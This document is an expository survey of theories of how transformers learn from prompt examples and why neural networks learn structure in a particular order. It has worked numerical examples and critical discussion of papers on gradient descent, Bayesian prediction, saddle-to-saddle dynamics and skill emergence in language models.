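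A second layer can take a second step, although no layer stores $w$. The first layer also subtracts from each example's stored answer the amount that $w=1$ predicts, so the answers 2 and 4 become the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights then adds $0.1\times(1\times 3+2\times 6)=1.5$ to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) introduced this construction.

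### What small transformers learned

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on ten-dimensional regression. Its predictions almost perfectly matched those from one gradient step at the best step size. Its weights also matched the construction, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the output, and averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged.

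Their most informative test used inputs larger than those in training. If the pairs in the example were $(2,4)$ and $(4,8)$, a step of 0.1 would move $w$ from 0 to 4, twice the correct value, and the prediction at 3 would be 12. The trained layer's error grew with the size of the inputs just as gradient descent's did, which would not have happened if the network had solved the regression exactly.

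Deeper networks did better than gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with two or five layers outperformed the same number of ordinary steps, but closely matched a variant they called GD++. Ordinary gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the inputs vary a lot and slowly in the others. GD++ also transforms the inputs at each step,

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,$$

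where the columns of $X$ are the prompt's inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that learning proceeds more evenly.

At about the same time, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary transformers, with softmax and MLPs, to several textbook methods. On noiseless eight-dimensional problems, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares, even with fewer than eight examples, when many vectors $w$ fit the data and least squares by convention picks the shortest. One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match wasn't good. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large $w$, and those with eight or more layers were closest to least squares.

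Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on a transformer's activations. The probes could recover the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares $w$ from around layer 12. One would expect a regression algorithm to compute them in this order. However, the probes had to be non-linear, unlike the readout in the theoretical constructions. Akyürek and colleagues did not intervene on these quantities, so the network may not have used them.

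### One step as the best solution

Why should training find a gradient step? Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that the lowest loss for one linear attention layer belongs to a single step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which makes the step longer in some directions than in others. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, and the step reduces the average loss over the $n$ examples, the best multiplier for that direction is

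$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

The first term in the denominator shortens the step in directions where the inputs vary a lot. The second shortens every step when there are few examples. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the multiplier is the same for all of them and the result is an ordinary gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a parallel proof for the same kind of layer. Ahn and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that training reaches this minimum.

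The optimum is only the best that one such layer can do. For one-dimensional inputs with variance 1 and two examples, the formula gives a multiplier of 1/2 on the average loss, or a step size of 0.25 in the convention of the worked example. This step predicts 7.5 for the prompt whose correct answer is 6. The prediction is too high because the step size is a fixed weight that has to work for all prompts, and this prompt's inputs, 1 and 2, are larger than usual. Over all prompts, the step's expected squared error is half that of always answering zero, while least squares would have no error.

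The architecture explains much of this result. A linear attention layer can only add up products of the query with quantities from each example, and the simplest useful product combines $x_q$, $x_i$ and $y_i$. A statistician might call the resulting formula a correlation or a form of kernel smoothing, without mentioning gradient descent. These descriptions all refer to the same calculation when there is a single layer, and the methods differ only when there are several.

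### Second-order methods

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss. In the example the curvature is $1^2+2^2=5$, so the first step is $10/5=2$, which reaches the least-squares solution. Methods that use curvature are called second-order, and the deeper networks seem to work at least partly this way.

Ahn and colleagues showed that, for transformers with several layers and restricted weights, certain critical points of the loss correspond to gradient descent preconditioned by the inverse covariance of the inputs. With many examples, this approximates Newton's method, but it uses the typical curvature, which training can store in the weights, rather than the curvature of the particular prompt. When they relaxed the restriction, they found a critical point corresponding to GD++, which does use the prompt's own inputs. A critical point need not be the minimum, but in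 their experiments with three layers the loss at these points was close to zero.

A transformer's final answers are poor evidence for choosing between gradient descent and Newton's method. In the worked example, ordinary gradient descent would predict 5.98 after eight steps with a step size of 0.1, close to the 6 that Newton's method gives. But in a direction where the inputs were ten times smaller, the same eight steps would cover only about 4% of the distance to the solution. Unevenly scaled inputs therefore make a better test, especially if the experimenter records the prediction after each layer.

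"Gradient descent" is at best a name for a family of methods that linear transformers use to learn from prompt examples, and the optimal method can depart from descent in the usual sense. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, Ott (2025) studied two-layer linear transformers whose layers share their weights, with two-dimensional inputs. For prompts of fewer than 15 examples, the optimal preconditioner only rescales the gradient, but for longer prompts it also rotates the gradient.

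### Language models trained on text

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the hypothesis to language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. If one drops the softmax, the contribution of the prompt's examples to an attention head's output is

$$\sum_i (V x_i)\,\big((K x_i)\cdot q\big) = \Big(\sum_i (Vx_i)(Kx_i)^\top\Big)\,q,$$

where $q$ is the query vector. The bracket on the right has the form of a change to a weight matrix. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products, with an error signal in place of $Vx_i$. Dai and colleagues therefore called the vectors $Vx_i$ "meta-gradients" and in-context learning a kind of implicit fine-tuning. But the resemblance is only one of form. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are errors on a specified loss, whereas nothing in this derivation makes $Vx_i$ an error of any kind.

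Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning in two GPT models, on six classification tasks. With examples in the prompt, the models correctly answered at least 85% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected. But the models were more accurate overall with a prompt, which weakens this evidence. On one sentiment task, the smaller model with a prompt correctly answered 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected and 92.7% of all questions. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes.

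Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the literature had conflated two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that models trained on ordinary text have such weights. Proofs by construction and experiments on networks trained solely on regression prompts support only the first claim.

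They then tested the latter on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but the model's answers changed considerably when the order changed. Its answers also varied more than those of copies fine-tuned with methods that process examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the same examples that they put in the prompt. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of only 42% on a news classification task, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to prompting with far fewer.

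The argument from order does not exclude every version of the hypothesis. In LLaMA, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a layer would correct the first example's stored answer using less data than the last one's. Suppose the pairs are $(1,2)$ and $(2,5)$, which no line through zero fits exactly. Two layers that each take a step of 0.1 under this restriction predict 5.70 at $x=3$ in that order and 5.64 in the reverse order. This example does not show whether such effects could be as large as those in LLaMA.

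Shen and colleagues also argued that the constructed weight matrices contain far more zeros than LLaMA's. This objection is less persuasive because rotating the coordinates of the activations would remove the zeros without changing what the network computes. They also could not test every inner model that LLaMA might contain, and tried updating only the value weights in one middle layer or one deep layer. Their experiments are strong evidence against the idea that prompting amounts to fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on some unknown inner model.

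Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an MLP before the attention layer allows gradient descent on transformed inputs, which can fit curves as well as lines. Some later work also keeps gradient descent but changes the inner model. For example, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a related method, kernel gradient descent, for classification with softmax attention.

### An exact identity and its limits

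A more general result appears in *Learning without training*, where Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show that the effect of a prompt is always equivalent to a change in weights. Let $A(x)$ be the output of an attention layer for the query alone, and $A(C,x)$ its output when the context $C$ comes first. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight matrix $W$. If $A(x)$ is not zero, then

$$W A(C,x) = (W+\Delta W)\,A(x), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

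Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ confirms this, because the factor $A(x)^\top A(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(A(C,x)-A(x))$, the effect of the context. With single numbers, if $W=5$ and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 3, the product rises from 10 to 15. Leaving the attention output at 2 and raising $W$ to 7.5 also gives 15. Dherin and colleagues prove that $\Delta W$ is the smallest matrix with this effect, and extend the identity to many layers. In a ten-layer transformer, the outputs with the context differed from those with the changed weights by about one part in a million.

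The identity holds for every prompt and every set of weights, including random ones. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. An untrained network satisfies it but learns nothing from its prompts, so the identity cannot explain why a trained network learns from them. As Dherin and colleagues stress, the network never computes $\Delta W$. This weight change also differs for each query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

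Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form is a consequence of algebra. Any sequence $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$ can be written this way, by choosing at each step a linear loss whose gradient is $-G_i$ divided by the step size. A claim about learning also requires showing that the changes reduce a loss that matters for the task.

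Dherin and colleagues offer some evidence that transformers learn from prompt examples by gradient descent. With suitable weights and linear attention, their update reduces to an ordinary least-squares step. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates lowered the test error much as fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions to the fine-tuning updates. These findings go beyond the identity, but they concern a network trained specifically to solve regression from a prompt.

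### The problem behind the procedure

Gradient descent is a procedure, so a claim that a transformer uses it belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. Akyürek and colleagues discuss their results in Marr's terms, but they place the comparison of predictions at the computational level and only the search for intermediate quantities at the algorithmic level. This makes sense if "least squares" names a function from examples to predictions rather than a way of calculating it. But a computational-level account should also explain why that function suits the problem.

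The problem is to predict an answer without knowing which task produced the examples. For squared error, the best prediction is the average answer over all tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt. In one-dimensional regression, if $w$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate is

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

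This is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. With $\tau^2=1$ and no noise, the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ give $\hat w = 10/5 = 2$ and a prediction of 6 at 3. With a noise variance of 1, the prediction falls to 5, since some of the apparent slope may be due to chance. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the spread of $w$, and at every setting the penalty that best fitted the transformer's predictions was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

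With a noise variance of 5, the best prediction is 3, the same as the result of one gradient step of size 0.1. The match is a coincidence for this prompt, since given only the pair $(1,2)$, the gradient step predicts 0.6 and the formula predicts 1. Still, stopping gradient descent early and allowing for noise both pull the estimate towards zero, so the two can be hard to tell apart.

Xie and colleagues applied the same idea to text a year before the gradient-descent papers. They assumed that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how the document's hidden states follow one another. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer this concept, much like the hidden states behind belief-state geometry. On this account, a prompt that pairs names with nationalities works because its examples share a concept. If the concept "name, then nationality"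 starts with odds of 1 to 99, and each example is four times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives, five examples raise the odds to about 10 to 1.

Prompts are still unlike ordinary documents, since biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model's error still reaches its lowest possible level, provided that each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural transitions between examples give against it. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly.

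They also trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network without attention, on artificial documents of this kind. Both learned in context, but not when the documents had no hidden concepts. The LSTM result matters because the construction of a gradient step relies on attention, while the statistical argument does not. Larger models also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory does not cover.

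### When the training tasks run out

If the Bayesian account is correct, a model's predictions should reflect the tasks it saw in training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by drawing every training prompt from a fixed list of $M$ vectors $w$. The predictor with the lowest training loss then considers only the vectors on the list:

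$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{m} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\,w_m}{\sum_{m} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_m = \sum_i (y_i - w_m\cdot x_i)^2.$$

Suppose the list contains only $w=1$ and $w=2.4$, and the noise variance is 0.25. For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the squared errors $E_m$ are 5 and 0.8, which makes $w=2.4$ more than 4,000 times as probable as $w=1$. The predictor therefore predicts 7.2 for the input 3. Ridge regression, which allows any $w$, predicts 5.7, much closer to the correct 6.

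With up to about 64 training tasks in eight dimensions, transformers behaved like the optimal predictor given the list of training tasks, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, the transformers moved towards ridge regression well before the optimal predictor did. The effect of further training changed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Below this threshold, more data per task brought the transformers closer to the optimal predictor, but above it, more data brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the optimal predictor still had the lower training loss.

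Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. Their result also challenges a simple optimality explanation, since these transformers generalised only because they failed to minimise their training loss. Weight decay lowered the number of training tasks needed for generalisation, and increasing network size raised it, which suggests that the missing factor is how hard each solution is to learn.

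### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) turned this suggestion into a quantitative model in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They adopted rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to the data under limits on computation. They trained transformers in three settings, each with a list of $D$ tasks drawn at random from a wider distribution:

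1. In "balls and urns", each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball. The model sees a sequence of draws from one urn and predicts the next.
2. In linear regression, each task is a vector $w$, as before.
3. In binary classification, each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The model sees noisy items with their labels, then has to label another noisy copy of one of them.

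Each setting has two natural Bayesian solutions. The memorising predictor $M$ assumes that the prompt comes from one of the $D$ training tasks, while the generalising predictor $G$ assumes that it could come from any task in the wider distribution. With balls of three colours, for example, $M$ finds the training urn that best fits the draws. $G$ adds one to the count of each colour, so after four red balls in five draws it gives red a probability of $(4+1)/(5+3)=0.625$. Raventós and colleagues compared these two predictors in regression.

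In all three settings, the transformers mostly behaved like $M$ when $D$ was small and like $G$ when it was large. At intermediate values of $D$, they first behaved like $G$ and switched to $M$ later in training. Earlier researchers had called this loss of a general ability "transient generalisation".

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a choice between the two predictors. Their model gives $M$ a weight between 0 and 1 and $G$ the rest, and predicts that the transformer's output is the weighted average of theirs. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of $M$ are

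$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^\beta.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss of $G$ on the training tasks minus the loss of $M$. The last term is the difference in complexity, $\log 2\cdot(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta)$, where the complexities $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the sizes of the two predictors' code and data after lossless compression. $M$ has to store every task, so $K_M$ grows with $D$, but $K_G$ does not.

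At the start of training, the second term dominates, and the transformer behaves more like the simpler $G$. As training continues, evidence for the more accurate $M$ accumulates and eventually outweighs its complexity. This takes longer with many tasks because $M$ is more complex and its advantage in loss is smaller.

The model has three fitted parameters. $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value of further data declines, $\beta$ how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ the overall weight of the evidence. In each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to transformer outputs at checkpoints from 11 training runs, without using the network weights. Averaged across variations in network width, prompt length and task dimension, the model explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs, the rank correlation for balls and urns was 0.97, and the agreement for classification was 0.92.

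It also predicts when generalisation fades. Setting the log odds to zero gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma\Delta L=0.1$ and the complexity term is 10, the switch comes after 10,000 steps. Doubling the complexity term delays it to 40,000. The time to the switch should therefore grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Experiments with balls and urns confirmed this, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve. If the two predictors become almost equally accurate, $N^*$ approaches infinity and the transformer keeps generalising indefinitely.

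On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may mark a very long delay in memorising rather than a permanent change. Wurgaft and colleagues saw their transformers drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks.

A model with so few parameters could not fit this well if its account of these settings were badly wrong. But Wurgaft and colleagues themselves supply the two candidate predictors, and the model applies only after an early stage of training in which neither predictor describes the transformer well. They also regard it as a crucial limitation that the complexity of a compressed program may differ from the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer. For example, wider networks memorised more, which the model does not predict but can fit afterwards with a smaller $\beta$.

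### Experiments that separate the accounts

The two accounts can both be true, because a network could use gradient steps to approximate the Bayesian answer, just as a cash register uses column addition to compute a sum. But they conflict when each specifies the predictions completely. The table below gives the predictions at $x=3$ for the original pairs and for pairs with the same slope but inputs twice as large. The Bayesian predictors use a noise variance of 0.25. $G$ uses a prior on $w$ with variance 1, and $M$ uses a prior that includes only $w=1$ and $w=2.4$.

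| Method | $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ | $(2,4)$ and $(4,8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of 0.1 | 3 | 12 |
| Two gradient steps of 0.1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |
| Generalising predictor $G$ | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Memorising predictor $M$ | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Testing a model on larger inputs can reveal whether it uses a fixed step size, and on this test von Oswald and colleagues' single layer behaved like gradient descent. Training a model on only a few tasks can reveal whether it memorises them. On the original pairs, gradient descent starting from zero with a step size of 0.1 never predicts more than 6, however many steps it takes, so it cannot reach 7.2. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on few tasks therefore cannot have been running this kind of gradient descent.

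Restricting the network to one layer also helps, because such a network cannot compute the Bayesian answer in general, and its errors are therefore evidence about its method. Nearly perfect answers from a deep network are much weaker evidence, so an experimenter would have to intervene, for instance by changing the remaining error that a middle layer supposedly stores for one example. If the later layers take gradient steps, the prediction should shift by an amount that can be calculated in advance from the construction.

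Neither account makes such exact predictions for language models, because nobody can list the tasks in their training text or write down the inner model. Shen and colleagues suspect that LLaMA recognises a familiar task from the examples and then relies on what it learned in training, which is closer to Xie and colleagues' account. Yet language models do not seem to be exact Bayesians either. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make after the next observation. A Bayesian who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads cannot expect to give it 70% after one more toss. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior knowledge for statistical models, cites evidence from the same year that language models violate this condition.

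## Why networks learn some structure before the rest

Transformers trained on a limited list of tasks often behave like a generalising predictor before switching to a memorising one. Many other networks also learn in a definite order. The final solution alone cannot explain this order, since two networks can reach the same solution by different routes. The clearest explanations come from networks simple enough for researchers to solve their training equations exactly.

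### One growth curve for each mode

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a linear network with two layers of weights, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. Without a non-linear function between the layers, the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes training because the output depends on products of weights.

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The gradient then depends on the data only through the table of correlations between outputs and inputs, which one can write as a sum of modes:

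$$\mathbb E[yx^\top] = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top.$$

Each mode links a pattern of inputs $v_\alpha$ to a pattern of outputs $u_\alpha$. Its singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data.

For a single mode, let $a$ be the weight that carries the input pattern into the hidden layer, and $b$ the weight that carries it on to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when $ab = s$. If the modes use perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, they do not affect one another, and gradient descent on the error $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$ gives

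$$\dot a = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \dot b = a\,(s-ab).$$

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. If they start equal, their product $m = ab$ follows

$$\dot m = 2m(s-m), \qquad m(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{m_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

where $m_0$ is the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve. At first $m$ grows exponentially at the rate $2s$, and later it levels off at $s$. It reaches half its final strength at

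$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{m_0}-1\right).$$

For modes of strength 4 and 1 that both start at 0.001, the times are as follows.

| Strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final strength. The loss falls from about 8.5 to nearly 0.5, stays there for a while, and then falls to zero.

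A single-layer network does not learn in stages. Its weight for each mode approaches $s$ at the same relative rate, so both modes are half learned at about time 0.69. Because the two networks end with the same function and the same loss, neither the task nor the optimum can explain why only one of them learns in stages.

The solution is exact only when the starting weights are set so that the modes do not interact. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. They saw similar behaviour in a non-linear (tanh) network on the same task, but warned that this probably depends on the problem.

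### Why broad categories come first

Children usually distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the linear theory to explain why networks do the same. One of its examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly extended version, all four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The modes below assume that the network receives each item as a separate input and that every mode starts at 0.001.

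| What the mode separates | Strength | 50% learned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (properties of the average item) | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals from plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary from salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak from rose | 1 | 3.45 |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger because it involves all four items and more of their properties. For larger sets of items, Saxe and colleagues generated properties by passing them down a tree with a small chance of change on each branch. They calculated that broader divisions of the tree have larger singular values, so a two-layer linear network must learn them first.

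The theory also predicts that some of a network's estimates will get worse before they improve. In the four-item example, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly is the sum of three contributions. The average item contributes 0.25, being an animal contributes another 0.25, and the difference between a salmon and a canary contributes −0.5. The total is zero, which is correct, but the network learns the negative contribution last, so the estimate rises to about 0.38 before it falls. This happens because training reduces the total error as fast as possible, even if the error on one property grows for a while. Single-layer networks provably never make this kind of mistake.

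This resembles children believing that worms have bones, but only qualitatively. The theory does not establish that children learn by anything like gradient descent. The network also does not always learn broad categories first, because the order depends on the strength of the modes. Saxe and colleagues constructed similarity patterns in which narrower categories differ so sharply from one another that their modes are stronger, and the network learns those sooner.

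### From saddle to saddle

Geometrically, the loss has flat stretches because training passes near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The linear network has a saddle point where all its weights are zero, because each layer's gradient has the other layer's weights as a factor. A network with very small starting weights begins near this point and leaves it slowly. After it has learned the strongest mode, it is near another saddle point, where the weights for the remaining modes are still tiny. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

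Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, showed that some learning happens before the loss changes. The network's patterns first turn towards those in the data while their strengths stay close to zero. This alignment takes a fixed time however small the starting weights are, whereas the learning that lowers the loss takes longer as the starting scale $\rho$ shrinks. At time $c\log(1/\rho)$, the network has learned the modes with strengths above $1/(2c)$, as long as it has enough hidden neurons for them.

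When the number of modes grows with network size, the separate steps merge into a continuous process. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even if the network learns the strongest modes first.

### Dormant and active neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extended this picture to two-layer networks that need not be linear. They treat a neuron as dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably, and as active afterwards. With small starting weights, all neurons are dormant at first. Training then alternates between two steps:

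1. Each dormant neuron changes direction to increase its utility, and its weights slowly grow. The loss hardly changes. This step ends when the weights of one neuron reach a length of about 1, which makes it active.
2. The active neurons together minimise the loss, or cost, which drops quickly. This changes the remaining error and with it the utility of every dormant neuron.

The utility of neuron $i$ measures how well its output matches the error that the active neurons leave:

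$$U_i = \mathbb E_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\, y(x) - f_{\text{active}}(x)\rangle\big].$$

The steps separate because a small neuron changes direction much faster than it grows. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility determines the order of learning and when the next drop happens, and the cost minimisation determines the size of the drop.

The waiting time depends on how many weights multiply together in a neuron's output. If the weights start with length 0.001, a product of two weights requires an accumulated utility of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, while a product of three requires 999. In a linear network, the best available utility is half the strength of a mode, so this method recovers the learning order that Saxe and colleagues derived.

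*Linear attention.* Kunin and colleagues applied the method to a linear attention layer that learns regression from examples in its prompt. Each attention head acts as a neuron. The heads learn the directions in which the inputs vary, beginning with the largest variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, $T$ the sum of these variances and $N$ the number of examples, the loss after $k$ directions is

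$$\frac T2 - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{N\lambda_i/2}{T/\lambda_i + N+1}.$$

With variances of 2 and 1 and ten examples, the loss should fall from 1.5 to 0.70 and then to 0.34. Once the layer has learned every direction, its coefficients are those of the preconditioned gradient step that Ahn and colleagues proved optimal. Earlier in training, it performs that step in only some of the directions, and the utilities give the order in which it learns them.

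In modular addition, each number is encoded as a shifted copy of a fixed list of $p$ values, and the network has to return the copy for the sum. A frequency's maximum utility grows as the cube of its amplitude in the list, so the network should learn frequencies from largest amplitude to smallest. In a test with $p=20$, the list contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31 and finally zero. A network of 18 neurons learned the three frequencies in the predicted order.

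In the usual format, where each list contains a single 1, all frequencies have the same amplitude, so the theory predicts no order among them. The random starting weights then determine the outcome, as in the competition between frequencies that He and colleagues described.

The predictions lay close to the measured curves in all these experiments, but Kunin and colleagues give no error figures for the fits. Their timing formulas for attention and modular addition give only lower bounds, because they assume that dormant neurons align instantly. The close matches in timing come from running the two-step procedure numerically. Only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, did they prove that the procedure converges to gradient descent as the step size and starting weights shrink toward zero. The theory covers only two-layer networks, and loss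 curves in practice often have no visible steps.

### Depth, noise and the optimiser

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long deeper networks take to leave the first saddle. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at ordinary size, each small layer grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other small layers. With one small layer, the escape time hardly depends on $\varepsilon$. With two, it grows as the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, and with three or more, it grows as $1/\varepsilon$ raised to the power $r-2$. With four small layers, for example, a starting scale ten times smaller makes the escape time a hundred times longer. In every case, a stronger correlation between inputs and output shortens the escape time proportionally, and adding layers of ordinary size changes only the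 constant of proportionality. For each $r$ from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted that constant at one starting scale and accurately predicted the escape times at other scales.

They also found that a network with a single output starts to learn several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle, instead of in stages. The linear theory suggests this happens because the correlations between the inputs and one output form only one mode. The result applies to smooth activation functions such as tanh, and only to the escape from the first saddle.

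Most training uses a random batch of examples for each step, which adds noise to the gradient. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that with this noise, deep linear networks still learn the modes in order of strength but take longer to learn each one. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it, so the noise carries information about the network's progress.

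A different optimiser can reverse the order. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method meant to find flat regions of the loss, first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed this method for a two-layer diagonal network trained to classify one example. If feature $j$ has strength $\mu_j$, its coefficient grows at the relative rate

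$$2\mu_j\left(1 - \frac{\rho\mu_j}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ increases with the size of the weights. (The rates refer to a rescaled time, which does not affect comparisons between features.) Under ordinary gradient descent $\rho$ is zero, and the strongest feature always grows fastest. Take strengths of 1 and 2, with $\rho=1$. At $n=2.4$, the weaker feature grows at a rate of 1.17 and the stronger at 0.67. By $n=6$, the rates are 1.67 and 2.67, so the stronger feature now grows faster.

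This reversal happens only for a middle range of starting scales. If the weights start smaller, they shrink to zero, and if they start larger, the strongest feature grows fastest throughout. When the loss vanishes and the coefficients settle into a fixed direction, they settle into the same one as under gradient descent, so an account based on the final solution would miss the difference. Moon and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and sharpness-aware minimisation emphasised faint background pixels more than gradient descent did. A feature's strength therefore determines its place in the learning order only for a given optimiser.

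### Learning order in language models

Nobody has derived the order in which a language model learns its abilities. The closest result is Karkada and colleagues' proof that simplified word embeddings learn the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table one at a time, strongest first. For language models, the evidence comes from testing copies saved at different points in training. Earlier studies found, for example, that models learn the statistics of short word sequences before those of longer ones, and acquire grammar and facts at different rates.

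In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed that skills emerge in a stable order across models, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. They called this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points in the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first point where accuracy passed 80%.

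The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about what a word refers to. They then learned to change case, change word form, and translate, in that order, before learning harder and composite tasks. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Two models trained on quite different mixtures of text and code had a correlation of 0.87.

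The agreement depends on how one defines learning. The correlations fell substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best accuracy. They argue that a weak model can pass such a relative threshold without being able to do the task. But almost any model that improves steadily will pass a fixed threshold early on easy tasks. Some of the agreement may therefore show that the same tasks are hard for different models, and not that the models acquire the underlying skills in the same order.

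Composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before only one component, and in three it came before both. One would expect a composite to come later anyway, because a correct answer normally requires both steps. The 22 exceptions are more surprising and suggest that models do not always build a composite skill from the components the researchers had in mind.

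Liu and colleagues also represented each task by averaging the model's internal activations on prompts it answered correctly. They predicted a composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variance, depending on the model, and had larger errors when they used only simple tasks. This links similar representations to similar learning curves, but it doesn't explain why either group of tasks comes first.

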